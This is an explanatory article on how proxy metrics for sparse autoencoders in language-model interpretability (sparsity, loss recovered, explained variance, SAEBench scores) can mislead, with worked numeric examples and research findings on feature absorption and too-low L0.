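# Stacked proxies in interpretability research: how errors build up from training objective to understanding

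## The chain of measures from training objective to understanding

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A language model is a long series of numerical operations, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model's designers choose the training procedure but not what the model ends up computing, and they mostly do not know what that is. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, looks inside the model for the concepts and steps that produce its behaviour. Researchers hope to use what they find to predict what a model will do, correct it, and catch dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

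A researcher who claims to understand part of a network cannot check the claim against a known answer, because nobody has a list of the concepts that a large language model really uses. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, quantities that they measure or optimise because the thing they care about is impractical or impossible to measure. They usually use several. They train a tool on one quantity, compare versions of the tool on a second, check with a third whether people can make sense of the output, and so on up to some practical use. They trust each measure because they expect it to track the next.

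### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A feature is a concept or property that researchers think the network itself represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Researchers usually assume that many features correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present.

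Most features do not have a neuron, one entry of the vector, to themselves. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

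Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that this can happen in a network small enough to check. They defined five input features themselves, so they knew the ground truth, and trained a network to compress the five values into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular. Features stored this way leak into one another, but rare features seldom occur together, so the leakage adds little error, and a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) filters some of it out.

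Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this account of how large language models work is still a hypothesis. A neuron with mixed meanings does not prove it, as a calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Their example has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires on one feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though there is no superposition.

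### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network designed to separate the features mixed together in a language model's activations. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to reconstruct each activation using only a few of its many units, called latents. A latent may or may not match a feature of the language model.

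In the basic form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into latent values $z$, and a decoder turns these back into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

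Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latent values. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Here is a tiny case. Let $x = (2, 1, 2)$, and give the SAE four latents with the directions $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Set the offsets to zero and let the encoder use the same four directions as the decoder. Multiplying $x$ by each direction gives 2, 2.2, −0.4 and −0.4, and the ReLU turns the two negative values into zero. Two latents stay active. The decoder adds them up:

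$$2\,(1, 0, 0) + 2.2\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2,\ 1.32,\ 1.76)$$

The reconstruction is off by $(0, -0.32, 0.24)$, which gives a squared error of 0.16. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times 4.2 = 0.42$, so the loss is 0.58.

Two latents are active on this token. The average of this count over many tokens is L0, the standard measure of sparsity, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The loss does not contain L0, because a count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The penalty on the sum of the activations, called L1, stands in for it, so the training objective already contains an imperfect proxy before anyone scores the SAE. If the first latent in the example drops from 2 to 1.95, the squared error grows by 0.0025 and the penalty falls by 0.005. The loss improves, even though the reconstruction is worse and L0 is still 2.

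Several variants of the SAE exist largely to get around this shrinkage, or to control L0 more directly:

- Gated SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use one part of the encoder to settle whether a latent is on and another to settle how strongly.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, set values below it to zero and leave values above it alone.
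- TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues introduced for language models, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents on each token.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply that budget to a whole batch of tokens, so that one token can have more than $k$ active latents and another fewer.

### Why there is no answer key

In most of machine learning, a team can tell whether a method works from one number, the loss on held-out data. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent for SAEs and found nothing satisfactory. Their first idea was that the best SAE would minimise the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together. This total did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed to them, and some runs with an L0 in the hundreds scored better on it than much sparser ones. They ended up reading through latents by hand, counting how often latents fired, measuring reconstruction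 error, and using toy models with known features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues wrote "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is" when they announced SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs.

An SAE may fail to recover the true features even if activations come from a fixed dictionary, $x = D^{*}z^{*} + \epsilon$, where $D^{*}$ holds the true directions, $z^{*}$ holds their true strengths, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The SAE is identifiable if training recovers $D^{*}$ and $z^{*}$ up to the order and scale of their entries. Older results on dictionary learning guarantee this when the directions are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think that large language models probably do not meet this condition, in which case several different sparse combinations can produce the same activation. They report that two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half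 of their latents. Both SAEs may reconstruct activations well, but they cannot both be the complete list of features the model uses, though each may hold part of it.

Researchers can be confident and wrong even about a tiny network to which they have full access. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a family of algebraic tasks that includes modular addition. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues worked out an algorithm for these networks, and nothing in their experiments suggested that the explanation was provisional. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both explanations incomplete and proposed a third that covers the two.

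### The links and their assumptions

Researchers have no answer key, so they use a chain of five measures: the training objective, scores that take little compute, ratings of legibility, a causal account of the mechanism, and practical use.

Researchers train SAEs on the loss given above, then compare the finished SAEs using scores that take little compute. They measure sparsity with L0 and fidelity with either explained variance or loss recovered. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. Loss recovered is how much of the model's prediction ability remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. In moving from the objective to these scores, researchers assume that a reconstruction with a small squared error keeps the parts of the activation that matter to the model. This assumption can fail because squared error weights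 every direction equally, while the model's later layers may depend on some directions more than others. Gao and colleagues warn that an SAE with remaining error may fail to capture the features most relevant to behaviour.

The next measure is legibility, which is whether a person, or a language model standing in for one, can look at the texts on which a latent is active and say what they have in common. The assumption is that the network's own features are sparse, so the sparsest faithful code will also be the one whose latents stand for single concepts. Gao and colleagues point to a limiting case where this fails completely. An SAE with unlimited latents could devote one latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its latents would have no structure. Nobody trains such an SAE, but the example shows that legibility doesn't necessarily improve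 when reconstruction and sparsity do.

Next, researchers want a causal account, which describes the components the network uses to produce a behaviour and is backed by experiments that change those components. This step assumes that a latent which makes sense to a reader plays the matching role in the network, and it may not. An SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could reflect patterns in the text that the model records but never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested this for a handful of latents, including one that responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When they set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, and when they held it at its maximum, the probability of Arabic text rose. The link from legibility to cause therefore held up well for this latent,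 although it did not fire on the common prefix "al-", where another latent fired instead. Bricken and colleagues say they picked these latents because they were easy to analyse, so the case shows that the link can hold but not how often it does.

The last measure is practical use, such as detecting harmful requests or finding a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model. This use assumes that the mechanism a researcher found on test prompts also operates in the cases that matter later. Barez and colleagues list this among the field's classic pitfalls, because a set of components can be sufficient for a behaviour on the test examples and still leave out edge cases or a second pathway that does the same job. A safety team that found no mechanism for deception in the part of the model it examined would have learned little about the rest.

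Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability should skip the middle of the chain and judge its methods by performance on well-chosen practical tasks instead of internal scores. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that a practical task is also a proxy. Success on it is informative only if the method has identified structure that matters beyond the task and ruled out other internal explanations that would pass the task but fail on the real goal. That seems right, but the same requirement applies to loss recovered and legibility, which are further from the goal and need more assumptions to connect them to it.

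### Why researchers compare on the cheap scores

Even if practical use is what counts, testing every SAE on it would take a lot of time and compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes how SAEs improve through many small comparisons, such as trying a different penalty, a changed activation function, or an extra term in the loss. To tell whether each change helped, researchers need SAEs at several sizes and sparsity levels.

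Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained and scored more than 200 SAEs for *SAEBench*. They published running times for SAEs with about 16,000 latents on a single consumer graphics card. The core scores, mainly L0 and loss recovered, took about 9 minutes per SAE. The full suite took about 65 minutes per SAE, plus 107 minutes of preparation shared by all of them. At those rates, scoring 200 SAEs of that size would take roughly 30 hours for the core scores and nine days for the full suite.

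Even the full suite is quick compared with human studies. Karvonen and colleagues required that it finish within two hours per SAE and run from a single script, which rules out any test with human participants. Barez and colleagues call human studies a bottleneck because they are slow, expensive and subjective. Researchers therefore run the slower tests late and rarely, after they have already used faster scores to decide which designs to keep.

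### Three ways a link can fail

A score can be noisy. Evaluating the same SAE twice with different random seeds gives different scores, and the difference may be larger than the gap between the two designs a researcher wants to compare. Noise is the least serious failure, because repeated runs reveal it and averaging over them reduces it.

A score can also measure something other than its target. Chanin distinguishes this from noise, since an arbitrary function of the latents could give the same value every time and cleanly separate one SAE from another while having nothing to do with quality. Gao and colleagues give an example from automatic scoring of explanations. One latent was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "active on the word stop" earned a high score because the scoring method mostly checked whether an explanation covered the cases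 where the latent fired and hardly penalised it for covering too much. Repeating the test would not expose this error. Only a comparison with something closer to the target would, and often nobody can make that comparison for features inside a real language model.

Finally, a score can track its target well enough until somebody optimises it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The L1 penalty is an example. In the worked example above, doubling the length of the two active decoder directions and halving the two latent values leaves the reconstruction unchanged and L0 at 2, but lowers the penalty from 0.42 to 0.21. An unconstrained SAE can drift towards longer decoder directions and smaller latent values in training, so researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length one.

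Sparsity has a similar loophole that is harder to close. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". If the general latent stays off and the specific one carries the general latent's share of the direction, the SAE uses one fewer active latent with no loss of fidelity, but the general latent becomes an unreliable detector with an arbitrary exception. Researchers call this feature absorption. Testing whether sparser codes tend to be more legible in SAEs trained without sparsity pressure would not reveal it. Absorption appears in SAEs optimised for sparsity, so the sparsity score needs to be checked on those.

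## Sparsity and loss recovered as signs of good features

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting a fidelity score against L0, and most papers treat the design with the highest curve as the best. This assumes that the fidelity score measures what matters in the activation, and that good reconstruction from a few latents requires the right latents. Researchers can now describe quite precisely how both assumptions fail.

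### What the two fidelity scores measure

Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error of a trivial guess, the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than the guess. Many papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus this score.

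Explained variance leaves out what the model does with the reconstruction. Loss recovered takes it into account by comparing values of the model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the true next token. In the version that *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses,

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

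where $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after the researcher replaces the activation with a vector of zeros.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 when an activation is zeroed and to 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces it. Loss recovered is $1 - 0.2/10 = 0.98$, which seems nearly perfect. But a rise of 0.2 means the model gives the correct token a probability about 18% lower, on a geometric average, and a gap of that size can separate a model from one trained with much less compute. The score is high because zeroing does so much damage. SAEs often work on the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs, and zeroing it erases everything the model has computed up to that point. If a less damaging intervention gave a reference loss of 4.0, the same SAE would score 0.90.

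Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and reported a loss recovered of 98.2%. They also reported that, with the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Replacing GPT-4 entirely with that smaller model would therefore also give a loss recovered of 98.2%, but this would not mean that the smaller model can do all but 2% of what GPT-4 can do.

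*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) makes a similar conversion, but to training data instead of compute. The researchers trained a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the computation of one block of the model instead of reconstructing an activation. A language model then predicted the values of the transcoder's latents from written explanations of them, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions. With all latents replaced, the loss equalled that of a checkpoint of Pythia, an open model family, trained on only 10–15% of the data. Setting the block's output to zero gave a similar loss, so loss recovered would have been close to 0 here, compared with 98.2% for GPT-4. The comparison is loose because the models and conversions differ, but it shows how much the score depends on the choice of reference point.

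Equivalent compute is easier to interpret but hard to obtain, because it requires the losses of smaller models trained in the same way. It also depends on where the SAE sits in the model, since replacing one attention layer's output increases the loss less than replacing the whole residual stream.

Loss recovered can also exceed 1, as it did at one attention layer of Gemma-7B in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The text used to train that SAE differed from Gemma's own training data, and at that layer even replacing the activation with its average lowered the loss. Loss recovered also depends only on the probability of the true next token. If the original and altered models both give that token 50%, loss recovered is 1, even if the original model gives most of the rest to "cat" and the altered model gives most of it to "seven". For this reason some researchers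 prefer the KL divergence, which compares the two full sets of next-token probabilities and is 0 only when they are identical.

Squared error can still be a good guide to loss when ranking different sizes of the same SAE design. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the size of the SAE, squared error and the model's loss followed a clean power law. The link was weaker across designs. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs did less damage to predictions than SAEs with other activation functions. The relationship also no longer held when the team changed the number of active latents after training.

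### One direction can supply most of the explained variance

Explained variance counts each direction in proportion to how much activations vary along it. In many language models a few entries of the activation take enormous values at a few token positions, often the first. As Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show, these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. The SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly. If $w$ is the direction's share of the variance, then to a close approximation

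$$\text{unexplained variance} = (1 - w) \times \text{unexplained variance in all other directions}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. Those directions held about 1/890 of the total variance (the factor $1 - w$), so only 0.04% of the total was unexplained, and the reported explained variance was 99.96%.

The same dominant direction also distorts the choice of which latents to study. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions, then looked for the top 50 in SAEs trained from other random seeds. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Their explanation is that a TopK SAE can rebuild the dominant direction exactly in infinitely many ways, using several latents that each point partly along it and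 whose other components cancel. Removing one of these latents breaks the cancellation and makes the predictions much worse, so the latent ranks as important even though its presence depends on the random seed.

They tested the explanation by adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective, which increases the loss for these roundabout combinations. TopK was designed to remove that penalty, but adding it raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 moved only from 64.00 to 63.47, and unexplained variance outside the dominant direction only from 0.1394 to 0.1387. Someone choosing between the two SAEs on sparsity and fidelity would have seen little difference.

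Delisle and Tan's preferred fix is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred across runs, and the SAE did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions. The two Gemma 2 models they tested, where the direction is less dominant, did not have the problem. The fix does not settle the wider disagreement between runs, since the match rate over all latents stayed between 44% and 68%.

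In other experiments too, reconstruction held steady while the latents changed. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) tested ways of compressing the stored GPT-2 activations used to train SAEs. Unexplained variance stayed between 0.1355 and 0.1361 for every usable compression scheme, but the share of latents with a close counterpart in an SAE trained on uncompressed activations was 60.6% under one scheme and 37.6% under another. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, SAEs trained on a small network that does modular arithmetic stopped improving at reconstruction by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. A team that stops training when the loss flattens could therefore stop long before the latents have settled.

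Agreement between seeds is also only a proxy. Two runs could produce the same wrong answer, and a researcher can't rule that out without knowing the right answer.

### A test with 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of about 20 feature directions, with varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which arranges its latents in nested groups from general to specific. Each SAE had the correct number of latents, 3,200, and the correct L0, 20. To measure recovery, they found the latent with the highest cosine similarity to each true feature, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

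In one setting, every feature was active with the same probability, 0.00625. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained roughly 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

The other setting was closer to what researchers see in language models, with a few common features and a long tail of rare ones. Feature probabilities ranged from about 6% down to about 3 in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

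The long tail helps explain this result. Under the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Learning a feature reduces an SAE's squared error in proportion to how often the feature occurs, so an SAE can miss many rare features with little effect on its score. That matters if a researcher is looking for a rare feature. But rarity can't be the full explanation, because the three weaker designs also failed when all features were equally common.

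Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict sparsity limit on each activation, which leaves training fewer other ways to reconstruct the data. They doubt that the advantage is general and call it an artifact of the simplified synthetic setup, because TopK stood out no more than the other designs when they compared trained SAEs on real activations with versions whose weights were partly frozen at random values. That conclusion seems too strong, because the comparison used ordinary benchmark scores, which could not measure recovery of true features. TopK also recovered features best when they ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

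TopK found almost every feature in the equal-probability setting, so the information needed to find them was there, even if the test seems too hard. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions is crowded compared with the SAEs that the same team trained on Gemma-2-2B, which had between 80 and 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions. The test shows that explained variance of about 70%, at the correct L0 and with the correct number of latents, is compatible with recovering nearly all the features or nearly none. It does not measure the recovery rate in a real language model.

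### How the sparsity term produces feature absorption

In that experiment, features were active independently of one another. Real concepts often form hierarchies, and *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traced feature absorption to these hierarchies. Adding numbers to the earlier example shows how absorption lowers the training loss.

Suppose the parent concept "starts with S" and the child concept "the word *short*" have perpendicular unit directions $p$ and $c$. The word "sand" has the activation $p$, and "short" has $p + c$, because the child never occurs without the parent.

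The solution a researcher wants has one latent for each concept. The parent latent has value 1 on "sand". Both latents have value 1 on "short", so L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

Suppose the child latent's direction turns halfway towards the parent, to $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. On "short", this latent can then produce $p + c$ by itself with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the parent latent stays off, reconstruction is still perfect, L0 drops from 2 to 1 and the L1 term drops from 2 to 1.41. Nothing changes on "sand". The new solution has a lower loss under either measure of sparsity, so training moves towards it.

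The encoder can do this easily by using the direction $p - c$ for the parent latent, which gives an activation of $1$ on "sand" and $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short". Absorption works only because of the hierarchy. If the child sometimes appeared alone, with activation $c$, the merged latent would wrongly add some of the parent direction and leave a squared error of at least 0.5.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the account in a toy model with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features were active independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. The researchers then made one change, so that feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0. The latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took on part of feature 0's direction. The other two latents remained correct.

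They then looked for the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models. One latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81. It was not active on "short", though the model could spell it, but a latent for the word "short" was. That latent's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, doing so no longer had a significant effect. This shows that the model was using the parent concept through the child's latent.

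Absorption occurred in every language model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. No SAE latent performed as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations with labelled examples. These results all come from one task, identifying first letters, for which the correct answers are known. Their measure probably undercounts absorption on that task, since it counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent dominates.

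Adjusting L0 does not remove the problem, because sparser SAEs tended to have latents with few false alarms but many misses, and denser ones the reverse. Inspecting the texts on which a latent is most active would not reveal the problem either. Those texts would all contain words starting with S, and the researcher would never see the texts that contain such words but don't activate the latent.

Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, works out when a related failure becomes worthwhile. There the general concept swallows the specific ones: the SAE uses a single latent for "fruit" in place of separate latents for apple, banana and pear. Suppose $k$ children are active at once, each differs from the shared direction by a remainder of size $\alpha$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using only the parent saves $k - 1$ latents and adds a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it becomes cheaper when

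$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

With three children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. Zhang compared parent and child directions in SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, using families of related words, and the directions followed the predicted ordering. On held-out families, the partial correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. This supports the idea that the merging follows from the objective rather than from chance in training.

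### Too low an L0 mixes correlated features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, the number of features that are really active, and that an SAE with a lower L0 will learn the wrong latents because they give better reconstruction. This conflicts with plots of fidelity against sparsity, where L0 is a free choice.

A small calculation shows why. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular features of length one, and suppose $b$ is present on 80% of the tokens where $a$ is. The SAE may use only one latent on these tokens. If that latent has the correct direction $a$, it misses $b$ whenever $b$ is present, and the average squared error is 0.8. If its direction is $a + 0.8b$ instead, the squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ when $b$ is present and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ when it isn't, so the average falls to $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. The mixed latent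 reconstructs much better, but it no longer represents a single feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this in toy models. The smallest had five features, with an average of two active at a time. They started an SAE at the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four picked up a positive component of it, and when it tended not to occur with them, the component was negative. The negative case is worrying because most concepts in a language rarely occur together. They give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

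In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, even though its latents were mixtures of features. An SAE built by hand from the correct features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAE explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one. Someone choosing between them by the usual plot of sparsity against reconstruction would therefore reject the SAE with the correct features.

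This depends on L0 being below the true value. At the true value, the trained SAE found the right features in the same toy model. But nobody knows the true value for a language model, or whether there is a single one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the latents' directions. A latent that represents one feature should have almost no overlap with activations where that feature is absent, whereas a mixed latent will overlap with many of them. In the toy model, their measure of this overlap was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value.

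The results were less clear on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For one Gemma layer, the measure had a long shallow region instead of a clear minimum. In both models it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs near that point also did best on a set of more than 100 tasks that test whether a few latents can detect a labelled concept. Since many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse. The toy result is hard to dispute, but the claim about public SAEs is less secure because it relies on two further proxies agreeing with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found signs in Gemma that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others, so a single L0 may never suit every latent.

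### Errors of equal size can do unequal damage

The training objective scores two reconstructions as equally good if they are the same distance from the real activation. In early 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether equal distance also means an equal effect on the language model's predictions. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the originals, and compared how much each changed the next-token probabilities. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed them roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological. They seemed to systematically affect something the model's predictions depend on. If so, reducing squared error might not make SAEs more faithful.

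Later work explained much of the gap. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) pointed out that the comparison favoured the random points. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but a random error spreads evenly over all of them, so most of it falls in directions the model seldom uses. Lee and Heimersheim built fairer random errors from the difference between two unrelated activations, or between two artificial ones with the same pattern of variation. At layer 6, these errors disturbed GPT-2 about as much as the SAE's errors did. The match varied considerably at other layers, so the explanation is incomplete.

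The SAE's errors are therefore less strange than they first appeared, since any realistic error of that size does similar damage. Squared error is still a flawed measure, though, because it depends only on an error's length. Lee and Heimersheim's more realistic errors had the same length as Gurnee's evenly spread ones but affected the model's predictions differently.

SAE errors also have structure. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size. Larger SAEs mostly had high errors on the same texts as smaller ones. The part of the error they could not predict linearly seemed to contain fewer features that a bigger SAE might still learn, and they suggest that the SAE itself may introduce some of this part. If so, enlarging the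 SAE will not by itself remove all the error.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested artificial activations built from SAE latents. A real activation usually sits on a plateau, a region where small changes hardly affect the model's output. The artificial activations had no such plateau, even when their latents followed realistic statistics. They therefore lacked some property of real activations that affects GPT-2's output.

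### Training on the network's output

Squared error may measure the wrong things, so an SAE can instead be trained to preserve the language model's predictions. Braun and colleagues proposed such SAEs in 2024 and called them end-to-end SAEs. Their basic version replaces the activation with its reconstruction and minimises the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, together with a sparsity penalty. This removes one proxy from the chain, because the SAE no longer has to reproduce parts of the activation that don't affect the output.

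It also allows the SAE's reconstruction to be far from the real activation and still lead to the right prediction, perhaps because the later layers now compute it differently. Such an SAE would predict well but explain a computation that the original model does not perform. Braun and colleagues therefore recommended a second version, which also penalises differences between the altered and original activations in later layers.

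Lee and Heimersheim tested whether end-to-end training finds directions that matter more to the model. They pushed GPT-2's activations along the directions of latents that were inactive on a piece of text and measured how much its predictions changed. At an L0 of around 30, directions from the basic end-to-end SAE had the smallest effect of the three types they compared. Directions from ordinary SAEs had more effect than those from the second end-to-end version for small pushes, and about the same effect for large ones. This surprised them, and they suggest that the basic end-to-end SAE spreads its directions more evenly over the space, including parts the model hardly uses. They add that the comparison may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0. A large effect from an artificial push is also weak evidence that a direction is one of the model's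 own features, so the result is only slight evidence against end-to-end training.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates reconstruction, which is how closely a transcoder matches the output of one block, from replacement, which is how closely the whole model behaves like the original once the transcoders are in place. The two can diverge, and the corrections tested in the paper were trained on both at once.

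*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) checks whether a good match in predictions comes from the right computation. The researchers train transcoders on KL divergence, then test them in three conditions: replacing one block at a time, replacing all blocks while feeding each transcoder the original model's activations, and replacing all blocks while letting errors from earlier transcoders reach later ones. A transcoder that copied each block's computation would score about the same in all three, while one that had learned to compensate for errors elsewhere in the model should do well in the condition it was trained for and worse in the others. This check needs no list of true features, but a transcoder could pass it and still divide a block's computation into latents that do not correspond to the model's own concepts.

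## SAEBench and the audit of its metrics

If sparsity and reconstruction can mislead, researchers can instead score SAEs on the properties they want. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to do this. They trained over 200 SAEs, in seven designs and three sizes, on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE, so differences in score should come mainly from design, size and sparsity. The main positive finding was that one design, the Matryoshka SAE, did worse than several others on reconstruction but better than all of them on most other metrics.

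In May 2026, Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench's absorption metric, published an audit of the suite. Chanin recommended that researchers stop using two of the metrics on which the Matryoshka SAE had scored best.

### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench has eight metrics. Two of them are loss recovered and the auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict where that latent is active.

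Sparse probing tests whether one latent can detect a concept. Karvonen and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a text is in French or whether a biography describes a nurse. For each task they averaged every latent's activation over each text, picked the latent whose average differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a simple classifier on that latent alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. They also ran versions with two and five latents.

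The absorption metric measures feature absorption on the first-letter task. The researchers train a probe for each first letter and treat its direction as the true direction of that feature, such as "starts with S". They then measure how much of the SAE's contribution along that direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. If the main latent contributes 3 units on a word and other latents contribute 1, the absorption score is 0.25. Unlike the original measure, the metric also detects partial absorption.

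RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a researcher can change one fact in a model without changing a related one. The researcher copies the values of some latents on the word "Tokyo" into the SAE's representation of "Paris". If the latents separate the two facts well, the model will place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". A mask trained on thousands of examples determines which latents to copy. The final score is the average of a cause score, for making the intended change, and an isolation score, for leaving other attributes alone.

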